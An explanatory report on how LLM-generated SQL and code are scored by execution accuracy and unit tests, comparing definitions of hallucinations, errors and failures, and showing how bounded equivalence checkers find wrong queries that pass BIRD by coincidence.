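# Hallucinations, errors and correct results in the evaluation of LLM-generated SQL and code

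## How generated SQL and code are scored by running them

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from relational databases. For example, a sales manager asks which customers in France have placed orders, a program writes the query, the database runs it, and the manager gets a table without writing any code. Large language models (LLMs) now write most of these queries. Researchers grade the models mainly by running each generated query and comparing its result with that of a query a person wrote for the same question. They grade generated code in other languages similarly, by running it against tests.

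### Tables, keys and joins

A relational database stores data in tables with fixed columns and any number of rows. The schema lists the tables, their columns and the rules the data must follow. For example, a small shop's database might have two tables, `customers` and `orders`.

| id | name | country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | France |
| 2 | Ben | France |
| 3 | Chi | Germany |

| order_id | customer_id | amount |
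|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 50 |
| 11 | 1 | 70 |
| 12 | 2 | 20 |
| 13 | 3 | 90 |

The `id` column is the primary key of `customers`, so no two rows can share an `id`, and 1 identifies only Ana. `order_id` is the primary key of `orders`. The `customer_id` column is a foreign key, which means each value in it must match the `id` of some row in `customers`. Suppose also that `customer_id` is never empty, so every order belongs to exactly one customer. The schema still allows two customers to share a name, a customer to have no orders, and two orders to have the same amount, though none of this happens in the seven rows above.

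A join combines rows from two tables, usually by matching a foreign key with the primary key it refers to. This query answers the manager's question:

```sql
SELECT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE customers.country = 'France';
```

In effect, the database first pairs each order with its customer, which gives four rows: order 10 with Ana, 11 with Ana, 12 with Ben and 13 with Chi. The `WHERE` line then removes order 13, because Chi is from another country. `SELECT` keeps only the name, so the result is Ana, Ana, Ben. Ana appears twice because she placed two orders. `SELECT DISTINCT` would remove the repeat.

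### From the question to the query

*A Survey of Text-to-SQL in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a database administrator turns a question into SQL by hand. The administrator works out what the question asks, searches the schema and the stored data for the tables, columns and values it refers to, and writes the SQL. Researchers call the search "schema linking". Turning the question and the chosen items into a full query is called "logical synthesis", or "Text-to-SQL translation" in the survey.

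For the manager's question, schema linking connects "customers" with the `customers` table and its `name` column, "in France" with the `country` column and the stored value `'France'`, and "placed orders" with the `orders` table. Logical synthesis must then join the tables on `customer_id`, filter on the country and return the name. Both steps can go wrong without any error message. If linking produces the value `'FR'`, which no row contains, the query runs and returns nothing. If synthesis joins `order_id` to `id`, the query also returns nothing, because no order number equals a customer number. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, call such cases "deceptive failures", meaning valid SQL that runs but misses what the user meant.

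Linking gets much harder in larger databases. The survey gives the example of a library question about "genres" on "Labor Day in 2023". The database has two columns that could hold the genre, and the holiday fell on September 4 in the United States and on May 1 in China. A query may also need a table that the question doesn't mention. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, show a film question whose query has to connect `movie` with `actor`, which are linked only through a third table, `characters`.

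Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* that LLMs often refer to columns that don't exist or join the wrong tables when schemas are complex. Ten of the thirteen high-ranking systems they compare with their own therefore run schema linking as a separate step.

### Execution accuracy

Evaluators grade a generated query by comparing it with the benchmark's reference query for that question, often called the "gold query", which a person wrote and which counts as the right answer. *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) explains how the reference queries were made for BIRD, a widely used benchmark. Two annotators independently wrote SQL for the same question, and the team ran both queries. If the results differed, experts worked on the queries until everyone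 agreed. The experts then picked one query per question as the reference. The team reasoned that two skilled people would rarely get the same wrong result on a large database, so BIRD relies on matching results both to check its reference queries and to score generated ones.

Execution accuracy (EX) is the share of questions on which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query on the test database. For $N$ questions, let $V_n$ be the result of the $n$th reference query and $\hat V_n$ the result of the generated one. Then

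$$\mathrm{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[V_n = \hat V_n]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two results are equal and 0 otherwise. Three matches on four questions give an EX of 75%. There is no partial credit, and a query that crashes or runs out of time has no result to match (*ReToolSQL* (2026), for instance, allows each query 30 seconds).

A good deal depends on what "equal" means. BIRD's official check compares the two results as sets of rows. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, write the condition out. For a generated query $P$, a reference query $Q$ and a test database $D$, the check passes if, for every row $r$,

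$$r \in P(D) \leftrightarrow r \in Q(D)$$

Each row of one result must occur in the other. The check compares the results as sets, so it ignores row order and duplicate rows.

Suppose the reference for the manager's question is the query above, and a model generates the same query with `DISTINCT` and with the names in reverse alphabetical order. The results look like this:

| Row | Reference result | Generated result |
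|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Ben |
| 2 | Ana | Ana |
| 3 | Ben | |

As sets, both are {Ana, Ben}, so the generated query scores 1. A comparison that counts duplicates finds Ana twice on one side and once on the other, and gives 0. (Database researchers call the two rules set semantics and bag semantics.)

The lenient verdict is probably right here, since a manager who asks which customers have ordered wants each name once. It is harder to defend for a question about ranking. If a user asks for each customer's total spending from highest to lowest, the correct answer is Ana 120, Chi 90, Ben 20, but a query that sorts the totals from lowest to highest also passes. Sorting affects the score only when the query also limits the number of rows. A query for the single biggest spender returns Ana under one sort order and Ben under the other, so the result sets differ. Similarly, the check ignores duplicates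 only in the final result. Counting the names in the French result gives 3 and counting the distinct names gives 2, and the check catches that difference because it compares the counts themselves as rows.

The comparison is stricter about columns. Each row is an ordered list of values, so (Ana, France) and (France, Ana) count as different rows. The evaluation script of *MAG SQL*, a text-to-SQL project, uses the same set comparison, and in a comment just above that line a programmer notes that the check should try other column orders. A query also fails if it returns the name and the country when the reference returns only the name, even if the extra column is useful.

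Other evaluators use different rules to decide whether results match, so two EX figures are comparable only if the same rule produced them. The basic EX measure in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) checks row order when the query asks for sorting, and a looser variant allows missing or extra columns. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose whether to compare results as sets or bags.

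### Why evaluators stopped comparing the text

The first evaluations compared the generated SQL with the reference as text. This takes little compute and needs no database, but the same request can be written in many ways in SQL. For example, `amount BETWEEN 50 AND 90` and `amount >= 50 AND amount <= 90` return the same rows on every database, but if one is in the reference, a text comparison rejects the other. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) describes how Spider, an older benchmark, compared queries clause by clause instead. This method accepts some superficial differences, such as the order of two conditions, but still rejects a query that gets the same rows through a different construction.

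Ideally, an evaluator would check whether two queries are equivalent, meaning that they return the same result on every database the schema allows, but no general procedure can decide this for all pairs of SQL queries. The practical substitute is to run both on one database. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes this test as imperfect because a wrong query can happen to match on limited data, and a sound query can fail over a detail of the output that the user doesn't care about. EX is still clearly better than text comparison at recognising a correct query in an unfamiliar form, which matters more now that LLMs write SQL in so many styles.

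### Unit tests for general code

For code in general-purpose languages, unit tests take the place of the reference result. A unit test is a short program that calls the code with a fixed input and checks the output. If the task is to write a function `total_spent(customer_id)` for the shop, one test might require that `total_spent(1)` returns 120 and another that `total_spent(3)` returns 90. The generated function counts as correct if it passes all the tests, regardless of how it computes the totals.

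The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to score repairs to real software. It has 500 tasks from twelve Python projects, and the developer Simon Willison counted 231 from just one of them, the web framework Django. Some SQL also needs tests, because a command that updates or deletes rows produces no table of answers to compare. LiveSQLBench therefore compares results for ordinary queries and runs test cases for commands that manage the database.

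Execution accuracy is in effect a unit test with one input, the test database. Programmers can add inputs to a unit test for more assurance, but most text-to-SQL benchmarks run each query on only one database. Chen and colleagues note that a fixed database can hide differences that appear only with particular data, such as duplicates or missing values.

### The main benchmarks and their scores

Spider (2018) has 10,181 questions over 200 mostly small databases. BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases that average 549,000 rows, and it includes messy real-world values and written hints about what terms in the questions mean. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* uses company data for its 632 problems. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries often exceed 100 lines.

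Systems have little room left to improve on Spider. The score aggregator Wizwand listed a best result of 91.2% on Spider's test set in June 2026. Spider 2.0 was far harder for models at first. GPT-4o, which gets 86.6% on the original Spider, solved 10.1% of the new tasks. By the end of May 2026, the top system on Spider 2.0-Snow, a version with 547 questions, had reached 90.31%.

Scores on BIRD have risen more slowly. GPT-4 scored 54.89% in 2023, compared with 92.96% for a group of data engineers and database students. *Putting Task Expertise into RL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) reports a top leaderboard score of 82% and scores in the mid-80s for frontier models such as Claude Fable 5. The paper's own model scored 93.0% on a corrected set of about 500 BIRD questions. This is slightly above the human score, but the two are only loosely comparable because the human score comes from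 BIRD's original test set.

The remaining gap reflects more than missing skill. In November 2026 Memon and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent that could query the database before answering. It scored 77.26% on 796 BIRD questions and 97.4% on 227 new questions over databases published after the model's training data ended. The new questions may be easier, but BIRD's annotations are also unreliable. Jin, Choi and colleagues put their error rate at 52.8%. Memorisation, by contrast, raises scores. Without seeing any schema, the same model reproduced word for word between 48% and 92% of the reference queries in three public question sets.

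XLANG Lab recommends testing models on Spider 2.0 with its own agent software, and it asks for the final answer as a CSV file containing only the result table, without the SQL. Execution accuracy also depends only on the result a query returns. A hallucination, meaning content that nothing in the question or the database supports, occurs in the query itself, so scoring the result does not measure it directly.

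## What counts as a hallucination, an error and a failure

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination in generated SQL. Suppose a user of the shop database asks for the amount of every order, and the generated query joins `orders` to `customers` and returns the amounts. Every order has exactly one customer, so the join doesn't drop or repeat any rows, and the result is correct. The extra table is a hallucination under one published definition, but the query has nothing wrong with it under several others.

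In this report, a hallucination is content in generated SQL or code that has no basis in the request, the schema, the data or any real library. An error is a mistake in code that otherwise refers to real things and addresses the task, such as `>` where the question needs `>=`. A failure is a bad outcome that someone observes on running the code: the query does not execute, its result differs from the reference, or a test fails. Most authors define these terms differently, and some use "error" to mean a failure.

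### Faults and failures in software testing

Software engineers separated causes from outcomes long before LLMs wrote code. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service, an error as a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. They note that many errors never reach the output. Aditya Mathur writes in a textbook on software testing that "error" has no widely accepted and precise definition. He uses the word for a programmer's mistake, which leaves a fault in the code. By both definitions, a wrong boundary and an invented column are faults.

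*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) explains that a fault in the code produces a failure only if the run reaches the fault, the program's state becomes wrong, and the wrong state carries through to the output. Its example is a function that should return the median of three numbers, but one line assigns the second number where it should assign the first. For the inputs 2, 1, 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2. For 3, 3, 5, it runs the same faulty line but returns the correct median because the first two numbers are equal.

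Testers call this "coincidental correctness". In its weak form, the run reaches the fault but the state stays right, as with 3, 3, 5. In its strong form, the state goes wrong and the output is still right. Both can happen in SQL. Suppose the user asks which customers have placed an order of at least 50, and the model generates this:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
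WHERE orders.amount > 50;
```

The filter wrongly drops order 10, which Ana placed for exactly 50. But Ana also placed order 11, for 70, so the query still correctly returns Ana and Chi. This is the strong form, because the intermediate rows are wrong. In the weak form, the intermediate rows are right too. An example is a query that uses `amount >= 80` to answer a question about orders of more than 80, because the shop has no order for exactly 80.

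The term dates back to at least 1981, when Lee White, Edward Cohen and Steven Zeil used it in a paper that also appears in *Theoretical Foundations of Software Technology* (Chandrasekaran, White and Buttelmann, 1983). They used it for a test that takes the wrong path through a program but happens to produce the output of the right path. Their method assumes an "oracle", someone or something that can tell whether an output is correct. Like execution accuracy, the oracle they specify judges only the output values, not whether the program computed them correctly.

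Even a test exactly on a boundary can miss a mistake there. In *Avoiding Coincidental Correctness in Boundary Value Analysis*, Hierons gives the example of a supplier that takes 20% off the electricity bill of anyone who buys at least a certain amount of water, say 100 units. A tester tries a customer who uses exactly 100 units of water and no electricity. If the program wrongly starts the discount at 200 units, the bill is still correct because there is no electricity charge to discount. The test would miss the mistake however high the program set the threshold.

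Abou Assi and colleagues measured how common coincidental correctness is in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java libraries and their fixes. For each of 395 bugs, they added one check that fires when a run reaches the bug and another that fires when the program's state also becomes wrong. They found 38.1 times more tests with strong coincidental correctness than failing tests, and 60.5 times more with the weak form. These test suites cover whole libraries, and most of the tests probably have little to do with the bug, so there is no reason to expect the same ratios in text-to-SQL. They also cite an earlier count from ten mostly small Java programs with artificial bugs, where 15.7% of 19,873 tests showed the strong form.

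### Contradictions of the question, the schema or SQL syntax

Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, describe their work as the first systematic study of hallucination in text-to-SQL. They say a hallucination occurs when the generated query contradicts the question, the database schema or SQL syntax. They divide hallucinations into six categories, of which the first three in the table belong to schema linking and the other three to logical synthesis.

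| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schema contradiction | 30% | The query reads `language` from the `sets` table, but that column belongs to `set_translations` |
| Attribute overanalysis | 49% | The question asks which player is tallest, and the query returns the height as well as the name |
| Value misrepresentation | 24% | The query filters on the gender `'M'`, but the database stores `'Male'` |
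| Join redundancy | 15% | To find a bond type in a compound with tellurium, the query joins `connected` as well as `atom` and `bond` |
| Clause abuse | 25% | The query adds `GROUP BY post.Id` when looking for the most valuable post that a user voted on |
| Mathematical delusion | 17% | The query computes a percentage with an imagined function, `DIVIDE` |

The shares add up to 160%, so the categories must overlap. The paper doesn't explain how the team sampled the queries, which makes the figures a rough ranking at best. The tested models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are also several generations old.

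The largest category, an extra output column, is arguably the mildest. A query with an extra column fails BIRD's check but could pass a looser one. Under this definition, it contains the same hallucination whichever check is used, because its text doesn't change.

Qu and colleagues call the distinction between hallucinations and errors "quite subtle". They use "errors" for problems that people typically detect after running the final SQL. This report calls those problems failures. A hallucination may lead to a failure but doesn't have to. In their example, a redundant table leaves the result unchanged, so the current evaluation accepts the query.

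This example fits the paper's own definition badly. A redundant join contradicts nothing if it uses real tables, matches them on a real key and obeys SQL syntax. A broader description in the paper's introduction, which includes "irrelevant" content, suits the example better. The clause abuse example has a similar problem. If `Id` identifies each post, as the name suggests, grouping by it only merges repeated rows. If the two queries also join the tables in the same way, they should return the same post unless two posts tie for first place.

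The study's main evidence that its method reduces hallucination is a rise in execution accuracy, from 46.35% to 56.19% for GPT-4 on BIRD's development questions. Execution accuracy measures failures, so a model that stopped adding harmless joins would not score higher. The paper does, however, also chart the reductions in hallucination by category.

Later papers have extended the categories in different ways. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) credits Qu and colleagues with two broad types of hallucination and describes the second, "logic-based hallucinations", as queries with the right schema items but the wrong logic. If any wrong logic counts, nearly every wrong query contains a hallucination, so the term does little to distinguish hallucinations from other errors.

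*Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) instead uses a mechanical rule for its join category, labeling a query "Join Redundancy" if it has more joins than the reference query. A program can apply this rule consistently, but the label depends on how the annotator wrote the reference. If the annotator used a nested query and the model used an equally good join, the model's query gets the label. The paper treats its labels as rule-based indicators because nobody has comprehensively checked them against human judgments.

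### The perfect-debugger test

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), which studies general program code, defines a code error as a defect in a program that is otherwise "grounded", meaning that the libraries and algorithms it refers to exist and the task is solvable. Under the paper's definition, a code hallucination introduces a thing, a property or a claim that doesn't exist or can't be true.

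One test for distinguishing errors from hallucinations is whether a perfect debugger could repair the code while keeping the same libraries, algorithms and claims. If a program implements quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, with one wrong bound, this is an error because the algorithm is real and the debugger only has to correct a condition. A program that imports `torchtext.secure_tokenizers` contains a hallucination, because the module doesn't exist and even a perfect debugger would have to replace the import. Code that claims to factor numbers quickly with the "Jordan-Perron breakthrough" method is also a hallucination, since there is no such method.

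The test carries over to SQL fairly well. A debugger can change `>` to `>=` and keep every table and column, but must replace a column that the schema lacks. The test works less well when the query uses a real but wrong column. Replacing `customer_id` with `order_id` changes what the filter refers to, yet both columns exist. Dasu and colleagues discuss a similar case, a real library function that is wrong for the purpose. They count it as an error if the function could meet the requirement under some reading, and as a hallucination if the model's output includes a false claim about what the function does. By analogy, a filter on the wrong column would usually be an error, but a comment stating that `customer_id` holds the order number would make it a hallucination. Some cases meet neither condition, such as when no reading of the question fits the column and the output contains no claim about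 it.

They call a response correct only if it is grounded and does the right thing, so a program with an invented claim is a hallucination even if its output is right. Some hallucinations prevent the code from parsing, and others make it call something that doesn't exist. A third type, which they call "factual", is a false claim in a comment, a name or the accompanying text, and the code could still run normally.

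SQL can contain this third type too. Consider a query that returns the order amounts under a new heading:

```sql
SELECT amount AS amount_eur FROM orders;
```

The shop database doesn't give the currency. BIRD's check ignores the headings, so the query passes regardless of the data in the table. If the shop trades in dollars, the heading is false and Dasu and colleagues would presumably count it as a hallucination. If the shop trades in euros, the heading is true, but the model had no basis for it. The definition used here covers both cases because it depends on whether the heading is supported, not on whether it is true.

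### Narrower and broader definitions

The narrowest definition comes from work on Oracle databases. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) defines a schema hallucination as a reference to a table, column or function name that the schema lacks or that Oracle's version of SQL doesn't support. One example is `O.ORDERDATE` when the column is actually `O_ORDERDATE`. The paper also defines a score based on checking column references against the database's catalogue, which a program can do without a reference query and without running the generated SQL.

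This narrow definition leaves out most ways of getting the answer wrong. Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions, with their system supplying the schema and checking the names. Of the resulting queries, 313 returned the right result, 13 failed to run, and 174 ran but returned the wrong result. Oracle rejects unknown column names, so none of those 174 can have contained an invented column. The paper later uses "hallucination" more broadly, listing four classes that include a "reasoning hallucination", in which the names are correct but the logic is wrong.

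Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Hallucination Detection for LLM-based Text-to-SQL Generation via Two-Stage Metamorphic Testing*. They write that hallucinations "directly yield flawed SQL" that retrieves incorrect or irrelevant data, which implies that no hallucination is harmless. Their tool, SQLHD, detects hallucinations without a reference query. It changes the question in a way that should have a predictable effect, has the model answer both versions, and flags a hallucination if the effect doesn't appear. For example, adding "Show me" to the start of a question should change nothing.

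In one of their examples, the question asks for the major and age of every student who doesn't own a cat. With "Show me" in the question, the query returned 35 rows. Without it, the query produced an error or no result. The mismatch proves that at least one query is wrong, but it doesn't show why. The second query filters on a `pet_type` column in the `students` table, while the first finds pet types in a separate `Pets` table, so the column is probably invented. The first query is also wrong, because it puts the condition about cats inside a `LEFT JOIN`, which keeps every student whether or not the condition holds. In the terms used here, the pair probably contains one hallucination and one error, but SQLHD reports a single hallucination.

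Yang and colleagues also count a filter on a value that the database doesn't contain, such as the pet type `'rabbit'` when no student has a rabbit. This is too broad if the user asked about rabbits, because the question then supports the filter and an empty result is the right answer. The `'FR'` filter in the shop database is different, because the user said "France" and the database stores `'France'`.

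*OpenSearch-SQL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts as hallucinations database information that doesn't exist, failures to follow instructions in the prompt, and typing and syntax mistakes. "For convenience in handling", it also includes variation between runs, which arises because models usually pick each word partly at random, and any mistake caused by a small change in the prompt.

This makes some sense for an engineer, since generating several queries and taking a vote helps with all of these problems. But it makes hallucination partly a property of the model's behaviour across runs, so nobody could identify a hallucination of this kind from a single query. If a model writes `>` in one run and `>=` in the next, the first query contains a hallucination, but the same query might contain none if the model writes `>` every time.

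### Six hard cases

The table below illustrates the differences with queries that each have one thing wrong or unnecessary. It shows only the relevant part of the SQL.

| Case | Question | Generated SQL | Right result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented column | Which customers are in France? | `WHERE nation = 'France'` | Ana, Ben | Does not run |
| Real but wrong column | How much was order 12? | `WHERE customer_id = 12` | 20 | Empty |
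| Unrequested output column | Which customers are in France? | `SELECT name, country` | Ana, Ben | (Ana, France), (Ben, France) |
| Wrong boundary | Which order amounts are at least 50? | `WHERE amount > 50` | 50, 70, 90 | 70, 90 |
| Invented filter value | Which customers are in France? | `WHERE country = 'FR'` | Ana, Ben | Empty |
| Redundant join | What is the amount of every order? | `FROM orders JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id` | 50, 70, 20, 90 | 50, 70, 20, 90 |

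The next table shows whether each case counts as a hallucination. Some of the verdicts come directly from the papers, and the rest come from applying their definitions to cases the papers don't discuss.

| Case | Qu and colleagues | Dasu and colleagues | Mishra and colleagues (narrow definition) | Yang and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented column | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
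| Real but wrong column | Yes | Usually an error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unrequested output column | Yes | No, an error | No | Yes | If the prompt forbids it |
| Wrong boundary | Yes | No, an error | No | Yes | If it varies between runs or prompts |
| Invented filter value | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant join | Yes | No | No | No | If the prompt forbids it |

The invented column is the only case that everyone classifies the same way. It is also the easiest to notice, because the query fails to run.

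A few of the other verdicts are debatable. None of Qu and colleagues' six categories clearly covers a wrong boundary, but `> 50` contradicts "at least 50", so it meets their general definition. Their paper also has a close precedent for the real but wrong column. GPT-4 picked `dname` from a table of test scores where the reference uses `District` from a table of schools, and they blamed this partly on schema contradiction. Xie and colleagues list "mismatching database values with columns" among common hallucinations, which describes the filter `customer_id = 12` quite well. For the invented value, Dasu and colleagues mention that a hallucinating model may put a plausible but wrong constant into code that runs.

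The definitions disagree about whether the redundant join is a hallucination. Mishra and colleagues, and Dasu and colleagues, mainly consider whether the things a query refers to exist. Both tables and the key exist, so the join is fine under their definitions. For Yang and colleagues, a hallucination requires flawed SQL that retrieves bad data, and this query retrieves the right data. Qu and colleagues also consider whether the question needs the joined table, and this question doesn't. Yang and colleagues start from Qu and colleagues' categories, but the two papers disagree about this query because Qu and colleagues allow a hallucination to leave the result unchanged and Yang and colleagues don't.

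In this report's terms, the invented column and the invented filter value are hallucinations. The wrong column and the wrong boundary are errors, because each is a failed attempt to express something the user asked for. The unrequested output column is a milder error, since it exists in the schema but changes what the user gets. The redundant join is harder to classify because the schema supports it but the question doesn't call for it. Whether a harmless one should count depends on what the evaluation is for, and deciding requires evidence of how such joins affect results when the data changes.

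### Content and result

A query's result can be right or wrong whether or not its content has support, which gives the four combinations in the table below. Execution accuracy only helps to distinguish the columns (right and wrong results), and it does so imperfectly because the reference query can itself be wrong. It can't distinguish the rows (supported and unsupported content), so an evaluator who wants to know how often a model hallucinates has to read the query, or have a program inspect it, even when the result is right.

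The top left cell also includes some faulty queries. A query that refers only to things that exist can have a wrong boundary and still return the right rows if no order falls on that boundary.

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Supported content | A sound query, or an error that the data happens to hide, such as `amount >= 80` for "more than 80" | An error that causes a failure, such as `amount > 50` for "at least 50" |
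| Unsupported content | A hallucination that the result doesn't reveal, such as the heading `amount_eur` | A hallucination that causes a failure, such as `country = 'FR'` |

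## Wrong queries that match the reference by coincidence

Suppose the shop's manager asks which customers have placed an order above 60. The reference query is:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT customers.name
FROM customers
JOIN orders ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE orders.amount > 60;
```

A model generates the same query but with `> 50` in the last line. The shop's orders are for 50, 70, 20 and 90, so both filters keep only the orders for 70 and 90. Both queries return Ana and Chi, so the generated query passes. If Ben later places an order for 55, the generated query will wrongly return him too.

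| Database | Reference (`> 60`) | Generated (`> 50`) |
|---|---|---|
| Original seven rows | Ana, Chi | Ana, Chi |
| With Ben's order for 55 | Ana, Chi | Ana, Ben, Chi |

The two queries are a coincidental match, which means that they agree on the test database but differ on some other database the schema allows. For a generated query $P$, a reference query $Q$ and a test database $D$,

$$P(D) = Q(D) \quad \text{but} \quad P(D') \neq Q(D') \ \text{ for some allowed database } D'$$

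The shop database with Ben's new order is one such $D'$, called a counterexample database. A single counterexample database is enough to prove that two queries are not equivalent.

If Ana had placed the new order for 55, both queries would still return Ana and Chi, because her order for 70 already puts her in both results. The queries return different results only when a customer has an order above 50 and up to 60 but none above 60. A test database can have thousands of rows and no such customer.

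When two queries match by coincidence, the wrong one can also be the reference. In an example from *SpotIt+* (Tremante, He and colleagues, 2026), a BIRD question asks about districts where the average income "exceeds $8000 but is no more than $9000". The generated query correctly uses `> 8000` and `<= 9000`, but the annotator's reference query uses `BETWEEN 8000 AND 9000`, which wrongly includes 8000. Both queries return the same results because the lowest income in the test database is 8110.

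Other coincidences depend on missing filters or on duplicates. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a query that leaves out a condition such as `Salary > 50000` and passes because every relevant employee in the test data earns more than that. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a query that passed without a required `DISTINCT` because the data had no duplicates. Another query passed with `UNION DISTINCT`, which merges repeated rows, where the task needed `UNION ALL`, which keeps them. (BIRD's set comparison would usually accept both whatever the data.)

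### How a bounded equivalence checker finds a counterexample

An evaluator could add random orders to the shop and hope that one makes the queries return different results. A bounded equivalence checker instead turns the search into a logic problem. It considers every database with at most a fixed number of rows per table, and either finds one on which the queries' results differ or proves that none exists within that limit. *VeriEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the checker used for both of the main measurements below.

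For the manager's question, one row per table is enough:

1. **Symbolic rows.** The checker creates tables that hold variables instead of values. The customer has an `id` of $c$ and a name $n$. The order has a `customer_id` of $u$ and an amount $a$. Each row also carries a marker for whether it exists, so the same variables cover smaller databases too, including empty ones.
2. **Schema rules.** The checker adds the constraints that every allowed database must meet. An order must belong to a customer, so $u = c$ if the order exists. With more rows, it would also require the primary keys to differ.
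3. **The two queries.** The generated query returns $n$ exactly when the order exists and $a > 50$. The reference returns $n$ exactly when the order exists and $a > 60$.
4. **The difference.** The checker adds the requirement that the two results differ. With one order, this can happen only if the generated query returns the name and the reference returns nothing.
5. **The solver.** The checker passes everything to a solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. If the order exists, the problem comes down to

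$$(u = c) \ \land\ (a > 50) \ \land\ \neg(a > 60)$$

Any amount above 50 and up to 60 works. If the solver returns 55, the counterexample database has one customer and one order for 55, making it smaller than the database in the example with Ben.

6. **Replay.** The evaluator loads those rows into a real database engine, such as SQLite, runs both queries and confirms that the results differ.

The replay matters because the logical version of a query is sometimes only approximate. For example, a query for the author of the most viewed post has no single right answer if every view count is missing, and the checker may assume a different order of posts from the one SQLite uses. Klopfenstein and colleagues' replay confirmed between 93% and 96% of their counterexamples, depending on the text-to-SQL system. The checker by He and colleagues compares results as bags or ordered lists, so Klopfenstein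 and colleagues had to add BIRD's set comparison, along with better handling of dates and text, before they could use it on BIRD.

If the solver proves that no values make the two queries return different results, the queries are equivalent on every database up to the current size, and the checker tries one more row per table. Klopfenstein and colleagues stopped at five rows per table. Starting small also keeps the counterexamples as small as possible, so a person can read them.

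The checker doesn't examine databases larger than the limit. Suppose the question asks for customers with more than six orders, and the generated query has `HAVING COUNT(*) > 5` where the reference has `HAVING COUNT(*) > 6`. The queries differ only if some customer has exactly six orders. With at most five rows in `orders`, both return nothing on every database, so the checker finds them equivalent. Such cases may be uncommon in BIRD. For the system with the highest official score, raising the limit from one row to two exposed many more differences, but raising it beyond three added little. The team tried limits only up to seven, though, so the results are weak evidence about differences that need dozens of rows.

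The checker also can't handle all of SQL. It failed to encode between 3% and 6% of the BIRD pairs, including some with functions that rank rows, and it timed out after ten minutes on a pair. In all these cases the generated query still counted as a pass. A replayed counterexample therefore proves that two queries differ, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that they are equivalent.

### How many passing queries differ from the reference

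Klopfenstein and colleagues collected the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems had generated for the 1,533 questions in BIRD's development set. They ran the official test, then used their tool, SpotIt, to search for a counterexample to each query that had passed. They also tried each counterexample database on the other systems' queries for the same question, which lowered scores by up to one more point.

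| System | Official accuracy | Rank | Accuracy after the search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32B version | 71.32% | 1 | 57.82% | 4 |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% | 2 | 59.13% | 1 |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% | 3 | 55.02% | 6 |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% | 4 | 59.00% | 2 |
| CSC-SQL, 7B version | 69.17% | 5 | 57.95% | 3 |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% | 6 | 55.80% | 5 |

The other four systems kept their ranks. All ten lost between 10.2 and 14.3 percentage points. The top system lost 13.5 points, or 207 queries, which is 19% of the 1,094 that had passed. The six systems in the table started within four points of each other, so their changes in rank are less dramatic than they look, although systems on leaderboards often differ by less than that.

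Some counterexamples contain data that no real database would. The schema may allow any text in a column for account types, and the solver tends to fill it with strings like `'2147483648'`. In a March 2026 follow-up to SpotIt, Tremante and colleagues extracted five kinds of rules from the test data, such as the range of each numeric column and the set of values in each column with few distinct ones. A language model then discarded or loosened the rules that seemed to hold only by accident. This step is necessary because the test data may lack the case that shows two queries differ. In the question about incomes, a rule that incomes start at 8110 would rule out the district at exactly 8000.

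The top system scored 63.43% with these rules and 60.10% when the same search ran without them. The rules reduced the number of flagged queries from about 172 to 121, so roughly 30% of the differences appeared only on databases that the rules exclude. Whether to count those differences is partly a matter of taste. A query that gives wrong results only on impossible data will never mislead anyone, but the rules rely on a language model's judgment of what is impossible, based on one database.

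The problem persists with newer models and harder questions. Klopfenstein and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 135 questions from Spider 2.0, and it passed 57. The checker could encode only about half of those 57 query pairs, mainly because Spider 2.0's queries use more advanced features. It found counterexamples for eight of the roughly 29 pairs it could examine.

### Which of the two queries was wrong

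The top system's fall from 71.32% to 57.82% probably overstates how often its wrong queries were counted as correct. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 of its flagged queries by hand. In 13 of them (26%), the main reason for the difference was a mistake in the generated query. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was wrong.

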